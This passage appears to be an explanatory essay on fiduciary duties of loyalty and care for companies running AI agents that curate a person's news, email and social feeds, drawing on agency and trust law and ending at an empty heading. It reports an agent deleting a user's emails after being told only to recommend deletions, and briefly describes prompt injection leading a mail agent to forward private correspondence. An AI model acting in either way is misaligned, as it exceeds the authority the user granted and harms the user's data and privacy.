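# Fiduciary duties for AI agents that curate a person's news, email and social feeds

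## What is an information-curating agent, and why propose fiduciary duties for it?

An information-curating agent, or curating agent, is an AI system that selects, ranks, summarises or suppresses information from many sources on behalf of one person, the user. The sources are typically an email inbox, news sites and social media feeds. Like a chatbot, the agent runs on a large language model, but a chatbot returns text and waits for the next question. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford University policy brief, that an agent takes a goal and then chooses its own steps, calling on other software and keeping a memory between sessions.

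Some scholars want the companies behind information-curating agents to owe their users fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that trustees and lawyers owe to the people they serve.

### From inbox to briefing

Suppose a schoolteacher has two email accounts, a few news subscriptions and a couple of social media accounts, and 400 items arrive overnight. The agent collects them, and may also search the web for other items. It scores each item against a description of what the teacher cares about. It then writes a line or two about each of the ten items with the highest scores, on a page the teacher reads at breakfast, and leaves out the rest. If the teacher has allowed it to act, it also archives the newsletters and drafts a reply to a parent.

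Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, list four modules that a recommender built on a language model needs at a minimum. The first stores the user's preferences, along with any relevant wider social values, in a form the user can inspect and correct. For the teacher, this could be a paragraph of plain English, such as "everything from the school straight away, local politics once a week, no celebrity news." The second tracks aggregate properties of the recent feed, such as how varied the topics were and which themes recurred, so that the recommender can drop a fifth article on the same bus strike. The third, a candidate generator, finds items within one platform or by browsing the web. The fourth, a reasoning engine, uses all of this to rank the items for delivery.

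That design produces a ranked list, but commercial products go further. If a product cuts off the list, the user never sees the low-ranked items. A summary replaces the sender's wording with the model's. Actions can be even harder to undo. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who reported in February 2026 that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to only recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

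### How this differs from a platform's feed

Software already chooses what people see on Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. Lazar and colleagues describe these recommenders as working in three stages. First, rules that need little computation gather candidate posts. Next, a more computationally intensive model scores each post, usually with a weighted sum of predicted engagement (such as clicks and likes), survey-based signals of quality and the outputs of classifiers that enforce the platform's policies. A final pass adjusts the order, for instance to avoid showing several similar posts in a row.

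Nearly all of this depends on tracking users' behaviour. The recommender estimates what a post is like from how large numbers of people react to it, and what a user likes by comparing that user's past clicks and pauses with everyone else's. Without constant logging, the results get much worse. Only a company that hosts the posts and records the reactions can make these estimates well, which is one reason independent feed-ranking services have struggled to become established.

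A language model can read the post itself and follow an instruction given in a sentence, whereas a platform's recommender needs months of a user's scrolling to infer the same preference. Lazar and colleagues infer that ranking quality would then depend mainly on the trained model and much less on how many people use the service, so a small company, or the user alone, could run a recommender that works across all platforms. The user could ask why an item appeared and edit the preference behind it, though Lazar and colleagues admit that a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced the result.

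This argument is largely about what designers could build, and Lazar and colleagues say that only prototypes can settle it. They acknowledge that the evidence on whether recommenders cause the problems of online debate is mixed. They also expect agents developed only inside the dominant firms to inherit those firms' incentives.

### Agents in use in late 2026

The best-known curating agents come from very large companies. In January 2026 Google announced AI Inbox, a view of Gmail that "filters out the clutter", according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, and highlights urgent items such as a bill due tomorrow. It identifies the people who matter to a user using the contacts list, how often the user emails them, and relationships that the model infers from messages. Google gave it to a group of testers first.

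Daily Brief followed in May. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), it works in the background once the user opts in, gathers updates from Gmail and Calendar, orders them by the user's goals and suggests next steps. Paying subscribers in the United States got it first, and in September Google began extending it to free users there, as Gangwar reported in *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026).

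OpenAI's equivalent is dots, a family of assistants. The Japanese version of the September launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent that has its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns the user's preferences as they work together. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill or watching several websites for a suitable flat. Dots are therefore general assistants that curate information as one part of their job.

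These products fall between the platform recommender and the design that Lazar and colleagues have in mind. They read the content of messages, but they also use behaviour, such as how often a user emails someone. Google tells users they can steer Daily Brief with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which conveys much less than a written statement of what they want.

The best figures on AI use for news come from the annual survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) puts weekly use of AI chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use was 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

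The survey covered chatbots, which mostly answer questions, so it measures curating agents only loosely. But some uses are close to curation. Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% get the latest news from them and 34% have them summarise it. A third ask a chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable.

### When one agent covers every channel

People have long relied on filters. A newspaper editor drops stories, a spam filter drops mail, and a feed drops most of what a user's friends post. Different organisations ran these filters and made different mistakes, which limited the damage. If the spam filter blocked an invitation, a friend might mention the party on social media. If one paper ignored a story, another might carry it.

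Using a single agent for all of these channels removes much of that accidental cross-checking. The agent applies the same preference profile and makes the same errors in every channel, and a message that would have revealed an omission has to pass through the agent that made it. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point about shopping and travel agents, whose users may never see the options the agent passed over. The problem is arguably worse with news and email. A traveller who suspects a bad deal can look up other hotels, but someone who never heard of a public meeting has no reason to look for it.

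The originals usually still exist. Information Age's *Get ready for Gmail's AI inbox* noted that early footage of AI Inbox showed no individual emails, but that the ordinary inbox remained in the menu just below AI Inbox. A user can check the ordinary inbox, but must then do the reading that the agent was meant to save.

There is a little evidence on how often people check the sources behind a chatbot's answer. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the share among actual users is a little under half. Clicking through only verifies what the chatbot mentioned, though, because it provides no links to the items it left out.

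### What a fiduciary is

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to use discretion over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. The standard example is a trustee. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for a child, the trustee decides how to invest it and when to pay it out, and the child is the beneficiary. In agency law, which governs people who deal with third parties on another's behalf, the person represented is called the principal. The duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to act for the beneficiary or principal and avoid unauthorised profits and conflicts of interest. The fiduciary also has a duty of care, which requires reasonable competence, diligence and skill.

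A curating agent resembles a doctor because both exercise discretion, and the people they serve see little of how they use it. A patient rarely learns about a treatment the doctor did not mention, so it matters a great deal whether the doctor had a financial reason for not mentioning it. The user of a curating agent is in much the same position with the 390 items the agent left out.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want a duty that governs conduct because they think requiring companies to disclose their conflicts of interest is not enough. They argue that disclosure only helps people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike what they read.

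In computing, "agent" means a piece of software, but in law it means a person or company that acts for a principal. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on the organisations behind the agent rather than on the software itself, because software has no legal personality, so a user could not sue it, and no assets to pay damages. These organisations are the model developer, which trained the language model, and the operator, which runs the agent for users and can change how it behaves. Sometimes one company is both. Their proposal would begin with regulated fields such as health care and finance. An agent that reads a person's email will come across many medical and financial letters, but news and social feeds fall outside those fields, and extending the duty to them requires a further argument.

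### AI loyalty and attention guardians

The idea predates the current products. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) complained that assistants such as Siri and Alexa appear to work for the user while quietly serving the companies that make them. They called an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the rest and put the user's interests first. They based this idea of loyalty on the duties of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, and thought that a loyal AI could outdo a human professional because it has no salary or pride to protect.

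That last claim is true of the software, but the company does have revenue to protect. Aguirre and colleagues recognized this, and much of their paper concerns business models. They argued that a conflict is likely whenever income depends on how the assistant operates, and that it disappears if income depends only on whether people use the assistant, as with a subscription or an assistant bundled into the price of a phone. They distinguished their proposal from the older idea of information fiduciaries, the legal scholar Jack Balkin's term for companies that owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. Critics had faulted that idea for leaving the advertising business intact. Aguirre and colleagues also left some hard questions open, including how to measure a user's "best interest" and what happens when a user's interests conflict.

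In *Frontier AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) proposed "Attention Guardians", language model agents that would filter online content for a person without mass behavioural data or control by the platforms. They would learn what the user values by talking with them about it, whereas Aguirre and colleagues had hoped to infer it from revealed preferences, meaning what people actually choose. Lazar was also willing to let a guardian be modestly paternalistic, as long as it was open about it.

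Lazar saw two dangers in handing this much to an agent. One is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a text that the agent will read. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so a malicious email could make a mail-sorting agent forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. Asking the user to approve each step would prevent this, but would remove much of the convenience. The other danger is that whoever shapes the agent's behaviour gains extraordinary influence, because the agent sits between a person and all of that person's technology. Lazar hoped that people would eventually run and control capable agents themselves.

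### Hosted and self-hosted agents

Whether Lazar's hope comes true directly affects the legal question. Daily Brief and dots are hosted agents, which means an operator runs them and can change their instructions or commercial arrangements without the user doing anything. A self-hosted agent runs on the user's own equipment, usually with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Open-source software for building such agents already exists, including Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, the program in the deleted-emails case. In mid-2025 Lazar and colleagues thought it plausible that personal devices would run that year's most capable models within two years. Some arrangements are mixed, as when someone installs open-source agent software at home but pays a company for access to the model.

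If users host the agent themselves, there is no operator with a conflict of interest, but the most obvious party to hold to a duty is also gone. Genasci Smith and colleagues would bind a developer or deployer only when an agent under its control acts for a user, and a developer that has published its model for download may not know that the user exists.

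## What do loyalty and care require in trust law and agency law?

When a company runs the agent, the duties scholars propose for the company come from agency law and trust law, which English and American judges developed case by case. American lawyers usually look up both sets of rules in the Restatements, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Courts often cite the Restatements but do not have to follow them.

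### What a legal agent owes a principal

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and another person agree that the other person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, as Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency, so the remaining candidate for agent is the program's operator.

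An operator may not qualify as an agent either. DeMott's *Disloyal Agents* (2007) explains that at common law an agent must have power to affect the principal's legal relations, for example by creating obligations for them. Garage mechanics and architects use discretion on a customer's behalf but fall outside this definition. An operator whose product only sorts the schoolteacher's email looks more like the mechanic, but one whose product also cancels subscriptions in the teacher's name looks much more like an agent. For products that only filter, agency law may be more useful as a model of what to require than as a source of existing liability.

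Section 8.01 extends the duty of loyalty to all matters connected with the relationship, and sections 8.02 to 8.05 cover the usual ways of failing:

- Section 8.02 bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party through its position. An operator would breach it by accepting a bookshop's fee for moving the shop's newsletter up the teacher's briefing.
- Section 8.03 bars an agent from dealing with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one. An operator that uses the briefing to sell the teacher its own storage plan is on the other side of that sale.
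- Section 8.04 bars an agent from competing with the principal or helping the principal's competitors. This hardly affects a teacher, but it would protect a shop owner whose inbox contains suppliers' prices.
- Section 8.05 bars an agent from using the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Emails from a fertility clinic could not feed the operator's advertising business.

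A principal can consent to any of this, but section 8.06 sets demanding conditions. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows it or does not wish to. The consent must cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line in the operator's terms of service saying "we may receive compensation from partners" would probably fail, because it identifies neither the partners nor the kind of payment. A notice that the bookshop pays the operator 5% of whatever the teacher buys through the Saturday reading list, with an option to refuse, is much more likely to meet the conditions. An agent that acts for both sides of a transaction must also tell each side that it does so, and an operator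 that represents a publisher as well as the teacher would therefore have to tell them both.

The remaining duties concern how well the agent does the job. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within its authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A human assistant who deleted the Meta researcher's emails after she had asked only for recommendations would clearly have breached this duty.

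Under section 8.08, an agent must act with the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, and an agent that claims special skill must perform like someone who has it. Operators of curating agents have little settled practice to compare themselves with. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks would base the standard on what the system is for and what it can do. An advertisement promising to catch every urgent message would presumably raise the standard.

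Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, if it has reason to think the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's work. A superior duty to someone else, such as a duty of confidence, can override this requirement. A curating agent's job is to pass on facts, which for an estate agent is incidental to selling a house. Nearly every omission error by a curating agent therefore raises a question under section 8.11 as well as under the duty of care.

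### What a trustee owes a beneficiary

Trustees have a stricter duty of loyalty. Section 78 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts requires a trustee to administer the trust solely in the interest of the beneficiaries, and it prohibits self-dealing and other conflicts of interest, with limited exceptions. Under the no-further-inquiry rule that courts use to enforce this duty, a beneficiary who proves that the trustee had a personal interest in a transaction can undo it or claim the trustee's profit. *Trusting Trustees* (Leslie, 2005) cites a draft comment to section 78 under which it makes no difference that the trustee acted in good faith, offered fair terms and made no profit.

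The trustee's version of the duty of care is the duty of prudence in section 77, which requires reasonable care, skill and caution in light of the trust's purposes and terms. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) explains that courts judge a trustee's conduct objectively by asking what a prudent trustee in the same position would have done with the information available at the time. Professionals must meet a higher standard than amateurs. A trustee who chose an investment carefully is not liable just because it lost money.

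The difference between strict loyalty and reasonable care matters for curation because the same omission can fall under either. Suppose the briefing leaves out an email about the teacher's pension deadline. If the ranking model ranked the email too low, the operator is liable only if it was careless in building, testing or running the product. If the operator gave the email's place to a sender that had paid for it, the operator has been disloyal, however good its ranking usually is. Taking the payment would be a breach even if the email had stayed in the briefing.

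### Liability for honest profits

Courts have long reached this last result, though it may seem harsh. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to transfer the lease and its profits to the child. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease, but thought that few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could take them instead.

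In *Boardman v Phipps*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1967, a trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. Two fiduciaries, a solicitor and a member of the family, were acting as the trust's agents when they worked out a plan to reorganise the company. The plan needed more shares, which the trust declined to buy, so the fiduciaries bought them with their own money, relying on information they had acquired while representing the trust. All the shareholders profited, including the trust. The House of Lords still made the fiduciaries give up their own profit, though it allowed the solicitor generous pay for his work.

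A modern equivalent might be an operator that notices from thousands of inboxes that customers are cancelling a software company's product, and sells its own shares in the company before the news comes out. The operator has profited from information it held only because people let it read their email, even though no user loses anything and many would never care.

*Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), from New York's highest court, concerned a joint venture in a hotel lease, in which Salmon managed the property and Meinhard put up half the money. Shortly before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a much larger development on the site and neighbouring land, and Salmon signed without telling Meinhard. Judge Cardozo thought Salmon had very likely acted in good faith, but still found a breach because Salmon's silence had denied Meinhard any chance to compete for the deal or share in it. The court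 gave Meinhard just under half of the new venture. Courts constantly cite the case in disputes about trustees' loyalty, although, as Langbein notes, it was not a trust case. It may be the most useful of these cases for curation, because Salmon's wrong was failing to pass on information.

Judges refused to ask whether a conflict did any harm because the trustee controlled the property and the records, and could hide a bad bargain. Lord Hardwicke worried in England in 1747 that there might be fraud the beneficiary could not prove, and Chancellor Kent repeated the concern in New York in 1816. Under a flat rule, trustees also know to stay out of conflicts altogether.

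Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and how that deliberation connects with what it does. On this view, an operator that includes a sponsor's payment in its ranking formula has a loyalty problem even when the payment doesn't change the ranking.

### Sole interest or best interest?

Langbein thinks the reasons for the strict rule no longer hold. The rule hardened in the English Court of Chancery around 1800, when that court was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses gave written answers to questions that lawyers had drafted without knowing what the witnesses would say, and nobody cross-examined them at trial. Modern courts can order trustees to hand over documents and testify. Professional trustees also keep detailed records and must volunteer information that they once had to disclose only when asked.

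Langbein argues that the rule punishes conduct that helps beneficiaries. In a 1955 Illinois case, Colbrook rented farmland from a woman who died fifteen days before the planting season. As trustee under her will, he renewed his own lease for a year because good tenants are hard to find at short notice. He told two of the beneficiaries beforehand, and the trust lost nothing. The court still made him give up his profit on the crop. By that reasoning, he should have left the land empty if he could not find another tenant in time.

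Langbein also points out that people tolerate many conflicts of interest elsewhere. A dentist who diagnoses a decayed tooth earns money by fitting the crown. The law punishes abuses rather than requiring a second dentist to do the work, because the extra cost and delay would outweigh the fraud prevented. Company law has likewise moved from banning directors' conflicts to regulating them.

Under the proposed change, a trustee would have a duty to act in the beneficiaries' best interest. A court would still presume a breach whenever the trustee had a conflict, but the trustee could rebut the presumption by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute, already goes further for some agents. Under section 114(d), quoted in JD Supra's *Sole Interest or Best Interest*, an agent who acts carefully for the principal's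 best interest is not liable solely because the agent also benefits.

Leslie, who also wrote the full-length reply *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*, thinks Langbein has not shown that the strict rule deters many good deals. A trustee who finds a good deal can ask the beneficiaries or a court to approve it first. Langbein's comparison with company law also leaves out differences that Leslie considers decisive. A shareholder who distrusts the directors can sell, and the share price reflects what other investors have noticed. A trust beneficiary may be a child, may know nothing about finance, and usually cannot leave the trust.

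Leslie also argues that trustees behave well partly because they regard self-dealing as shameful, and that a rule letting them profit whenever they can justify it would weaken that norm. Leslie expects more opportunism as a result, at least at the margins.

Langbein has a good answer to the argument that beneficiaries need special protection because they cannot watch the trustee. Imprudence is just as hard for beneficiaries to detect, yet courts hear a trustee's defence to that charge on its merits. But this does not resolve Leslie's worry about incentives, since a trustee stands to gain much more from disloyalty than from carelessness. Langbein and Leslie both rely mainly on reported cases and reasoning about behaviour, so it is unclear how often the strict rule stops a deal that would have helped a beneficiary.

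Langbein and Leslie also disagree about the exceptions legislatures have made. Most American states now let trustees invest trust money in mutual funds run by their own affiliates. Langbein sees this as recognition that trustees and beneficiaries can both benefit. Leslie points to lobbying by banks, including a 1992 letter from the New York State Bankers Association supporting that state's bill. Large operators of AI agents would probably seek similar exceptions for their own news and shopping services.

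### An operator with a commercial partner

Suppose a newspaper group pays the operator a dollar every time one of the group's articles appears in a user's briefing. One morning the teacher's briefing includes the group's report on school funding, which is the best article on the subject.

Under the strict rule, the teacher needs to prove only that the operator had the arrangement without valid consent, whatever the quality of the article. The operator's safe course is to refuse the money, or to explain the deal and ask the teacher first.

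Under Langbein's rule, the operator would be presumed disloyal but could defend itself by showing that a prudent operator with no such deal would have included the same article. This might be easier to show with software than with a human trustee, because an engineer could rerun the ranking without the payment. That test would work only if the operator had kept the original inputs and the exact version of the model, and if the payment had influenced only the final score. A deal can also affect which publications the agent searches.

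In arguing for the softer rule, Langbein assumes a transaction typical of trust litigation, such as the sale of a building, with appraisers, brokers and a file of documents. A curating agent makes hundreds of small choices a day, each too minor to justify a lawsuit, and the teacher would never see most of the evidence. Langbein accepts that a flat ban makes sense where a conflict creates very bad incentives and is hard to detect, as when athletes bet on their own team's games. Secret payments for placement look very similar, so even someone who agrees with Langbein about trustees could favour a ban here.

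The source of the money also matters. Trust law forbids a trustee from accepting a commission from an outsider, such as an insurance company that wants the trust's business, because the trustee would be tempted to choose that company. But American trustees may charge the trust itself a reasonable fee. The teacher's subscription is like the trustee's fee, and the newspaper group's dollar is like the insurer's commission. Langbein finds this distinction tenuous in some cases, since a trustee can also be tempted to charge the trust for services it does not need. An operator could likewise push the teacher towards a more expensive subscription, which is a conflict of interest even without an outside partner.

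If the operator owns the newspaper, the closest precedent is *In re Anneke*, a 1949 Minnesota case that Leslie discusses. For more than twenty years, a trust company bought bonds slightly below face value and sold them to the trust at face value. The trust document gave the company "absolute and uncontrolled discretion" over investments and mentioned sales from its own bond department, and the company sent regular reports listing the investments. The court still held the company liable, because the document did not authorise self-dealing in unmistakable language and the reports never made clear that the seller was essentially the trustee under another name. By the same reasoning, printing a newspaper's name above an article would not be enough disclosure if the teacher did not know that the operator owned the paper.

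### Is a curating agent more like an agent or a trustee?

Trust law and agency law differ most in who gives the orders. A principal can instruct an agent at any time and, under section 3.10 of the agency Restatement, can withdraw the agent's authority even if their contract says otherwise. A trustee gets its instructions from the settlor, the person who creates the trust, and then exercises its own judgement under the trust document. Beneficiaries usually cannot order the trustee to choose different investments.

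On this point, curation is plainly closer to agency. The teacher can delete "no celebrity news" from the preference profile on Tuesday and put it back on Wednesday, and the operator should comply both times. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* also starts from agency law. It treats the software and the company running it as one "agentic system", which uses independent judgement to pursue goals the consumer sets. Trust law also fits curation poorly because a trustee normally holds title to property, whereas an operator only has access to the teacher's accounts.

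But the right to give instructions is of limited use to someone who cannot see how the agent carries them out. The teacher who wrote "local politics once a week" could change that instruction every day and still not know which local stories the agent passed over. In that respect the teacher is more like the child in *Keech*.

Agency law has a precedent for this mixture. *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (Sitkoff, 2013) applies agency duties to advisers who have authority to trade in a client's account without asking about each trade. The client remains in charge but delegates the individual decisions. But the investor eventually receives a statement showing every trade, while the teacher receives no comparable record of the 390 items the agent left out unless the operator decides to provide one.

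Agency law seems the better starting point, with modest borrowing from trust law for the choices that users cannot see. Section 8.02 already prohibits payments from third parties without requiring proof of harm. Trust law would add a duty to volunteer information about how the agent has been working, and would more firmly bar operators from defending a secret conflict on the ground that it turned out well. Langbein's argument for allowing that defence would become much stronger if operators gave users a searchable record of everything the agent left out, with the reasons and any payments.

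Trust law may also fit better when users can no longer give instructions. By default, a legal agent's authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has died or permanently lost mental capacity. Someone setting up a curating agent for a parent with early dementia would need a written authorisation that survives the loss of capacity. After losing capacity, the parent would depend on the operator's judgement much as a trust beneficiary depends on the trustee's.

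Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, suggest that engineers treat agency law as a specification that lists harms to avoid and goals to meet. They find that current computer science work on aligning AI with human values leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest. The table below applies the same approach to curation by stating what each duty would require of an operator. The rows on conflicts, outside payments and confidentiality apply unless the user has given informed consent.

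| Duty | News | Email | Social feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Follow a limit such as "local politics once a week" until the user changes it | Leave messages undeleted if the user asked only for recommendations | Hide an account on every connected network if the user asks for that |
| Avoiding conflicts | Rank the operator's own news service by the same criteria as its rivals | Keep the operator's own sales offers out of the list of urgent messages | Ignore the operator's business deals with a platform when ranking its posts |
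| No outside payments | Refuse fees from publishers for including their articles | Refuse fees from senders for a higher place in the inbox | Refuse fees from influencers or advertisers for showing their posts |
| Confidentiality | Keep the user's reading profile from publishers | Keep the contents of messages out of advertising systems | Keep advertisers from learning whose posts the user reads or skips |
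| Informed consent | Name the publisher and the fee before the user accepts a paid reading list | Ask separately before showing offers that earn the operator a commission | Explain any payment for promoted posts before the user allows them |
| Care | Test whether summaries match the articles | Test how often the agent misses messages with deadlines | Test whether posts from close friends get through when the user has asked for them |
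| Disclosure | Report a major correction to a story that an earlier briefing carried | List the senders whose messages the agent archived | Tell the user when the agent could not reach one of the networks |

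## Do the objections to making online platforms fiduciaries apply to personal agents?

Legal scholars were proposing fiduciary duties for online companies by 2014, long before anyone could buy a curating agent. They and their critics had Facebook and Google in mind. Some of the criticism applies to personal agents almost unchanged, but much of it depends on how social networks make money or on how much they differ from traditional fiduciaries such as doctors.

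### Balkin's proposal

Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn sensitive facts about their clients. They must use those facts for the client's benefit, and a client can sue if they don't. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, pointed out that people now give equally sensitive facts to online companies, which owe them little beyond what the terms of service promise and can rewrite those terms. Balkin wanted legislatures or courts to impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on these companies. A company could then not use people's data against them, even if it had never promised not to.

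The proposal also had a constitutional purpose. The First Amendment gives some protection to the sale and use of information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and other privacy laws could fail in the same way. Balkin observed that a lawyer generally has no free-speech right to reveal a client's secrets, although a stranger who learned them might. By the same reasoning, if the state may treat an online company as a fiduciary, it may restrict what the company does with its users' data. Whether the state may treat a company as a fiduciary would depend on the service, the trust it invites and the dependence it creates, and the company's size would not be decisive.

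Two years later, Balkin and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggested making fiduciary status voluntary. Under the "grand bargain" that Balkin (2016) outlined, companies that accepted the duties would follow one set of federal rules instead of many state and local laws. The full essay, *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, warned that a company's ideology or its ties to people with money can distort the information it gives users.

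That warning describes the main risk with a curating agent, but the proposed duties covered it only partly. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes Balkin's definition, which ties fiduciaries' duties to "the information they obtain in the course of the relationship". A curating agent holds information about the user, but its main job is to choose what the user sees.

### The Data Care Act

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would "inscribe Balkin's scholarship in the U.S. Code", as Pozen put it in *Balkanization on Balkinization*. A 2019 version would have barred an online service from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense, but only if the use would also cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

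Neither version became law. The United States still had no broadly applicable federal consumer privacy law in 2025, when Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar reviewed the options for regulating agents in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. During the original debate, Harold Feld wrote in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law.

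Unlike agency law, the proposed Data Care Act would have done little about the bookshop that pays to move its newsletter up the schoolteacher's briefing. The teacher would have to show that the operator had used the teacher's identifying data, which it might not have done if it moved the newsletter up for everyone. The teacher would also have to show material harm or a highly offensive use, and a slightly worse reading list would not qualify as either.

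Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose a duty that fits curation better because it would prohibit companies from designing digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, would add specific rules for activities including personalisation and gatekeeping. These rules could easily include a ban on paid placement.

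### Duties to shareholders

The best-known attack on Balkin's idea is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. They agreed that the harms from dominant platforms call for legal intervention, but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right kind.

Their objections apply differently depending on who runs the agent. Suppose the teacher can choose among three curators. A subscription curator charges $10 a month and has no other income. An advertising-funded curator is free and sells sponsored places in the briefing. A platform-owned curator is also free. It belongs to a social media company and ranks that company's feed alongside the teacher's email and news.

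Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argue that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. A less addictive, more private service would probably earn less. Pozen quoted to Fitch a Delaware court's statement that directors must treat stockholder welfare "as the only end" within the limits of their legal discretion. Pozen concluded that directors will keep putting shareholders first unless a reform leaves them no legal choice.

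Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this argument confuses a company with its directors. The company would owe the new duty to users, whereas directors owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Directors may not break the law to raise profits, so they would have to make sure the company met its duty to users. They also risk little by treating users well, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions. Outside takeover fights, scholars know of only one case in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise shareholder value. In that 1919 case, Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do as much good as possible, and only "incidentally to make money".

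Large financial firms already work under duties to both customers and shareholders. Goldman Sachs manages more than $1 trillion for customers to whom it owes fiduciary duties, and its directors answer to shareholders. When the bankrupt retailer eToys sued Goldman, claiming the bank had owed it fiduciary duties during its stock market launch, neither Goldman's briefs nor the court's decision mentioned a conflict with the directors' duties to Goldman's shareholders.

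Tuch is right about the law for all three curators, but Pozen's point about discretion still holds. Unlike a flat ban on payments from publishers, a duty to give "due weight" to users leaves directors plenty of discretion, and they have every reason to resolve doubts in the shareholders' favour.

A harder conflict arises when one company owes duties to two clients with competing interests. Tuch acknowledges that this is common in finance. A social media company would face this conflict if it were a fiduciary for everyone on its network. The teacher wants the agent to skip a neighbour's daily posts about cryptocurrency, but the neighbour is also a user and wants people to see them. Richards and Hartzog note that fiduciary law can handle such conflicts by requiring impartiality between beneficiaries. But an impartial agent is not much use to the teacher, who wants one that takes their side.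 The subscription curator avoids the problem unless the neighbour is also a customer.

### A business model that depends on the conflict

Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook has little economic incentive to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They doubt that users' consent can resolve this conflict of interest. Surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know the company collected data to classify their interests and traits, and that an overwhelming majority did not want personalised advertisements.

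Tuch answers that temptation is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, so it is hardly an argument against them. Strict duties might force companies to change how they operate and give up some income, but that could be a good result, which Khan and Pozen should welcome.

Other advocates have also come to accept that fiduciary duties could disrupt platforms' business models. Khan and Pozen reported in 2019 that Balkin had ruled out dismantling Facebook's advertising model. But in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin expected fiduciary duties to transform existing business models. Richards and Hartzog would allow targeted advertising only in a transparent and loyal form. They write "so be it" if that ends the markets in which companies serve both users and advertisers.

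This answers the objection but makes the idea less politically appealing. Zittrain promoted the idea in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn’t Ask For* as a way to protect consumers without "heavy-handed government intervention". A duty that ends a company's main source of income is fairly heavy-handed, and the company will fight it.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the subscription curator, because the teacher is its only source of income, although it still gains by making itself hard to leave. The objection does apply to the advertising-funded curator, because a good briefing is short but the operator earns more if the teacher spends longer reading or if sponsors take three of the ten places. An advertisement beside the list would create a much smaller conflict if it had no influence on the ranking.

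A curating agent owned by a social platform may have the worst conflict of interest, even if its briefing contains no ads, because its owner sells ads in the feed. When the platform has nothing worth reading, a loyal agent would leave it out of the briefing, and the owner would lose revenue from the ads the user would have seen there. A rule against outside payments would not cover this conflict, because no outsider pays for the ranking.

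### The comparison with doctors and lawyers

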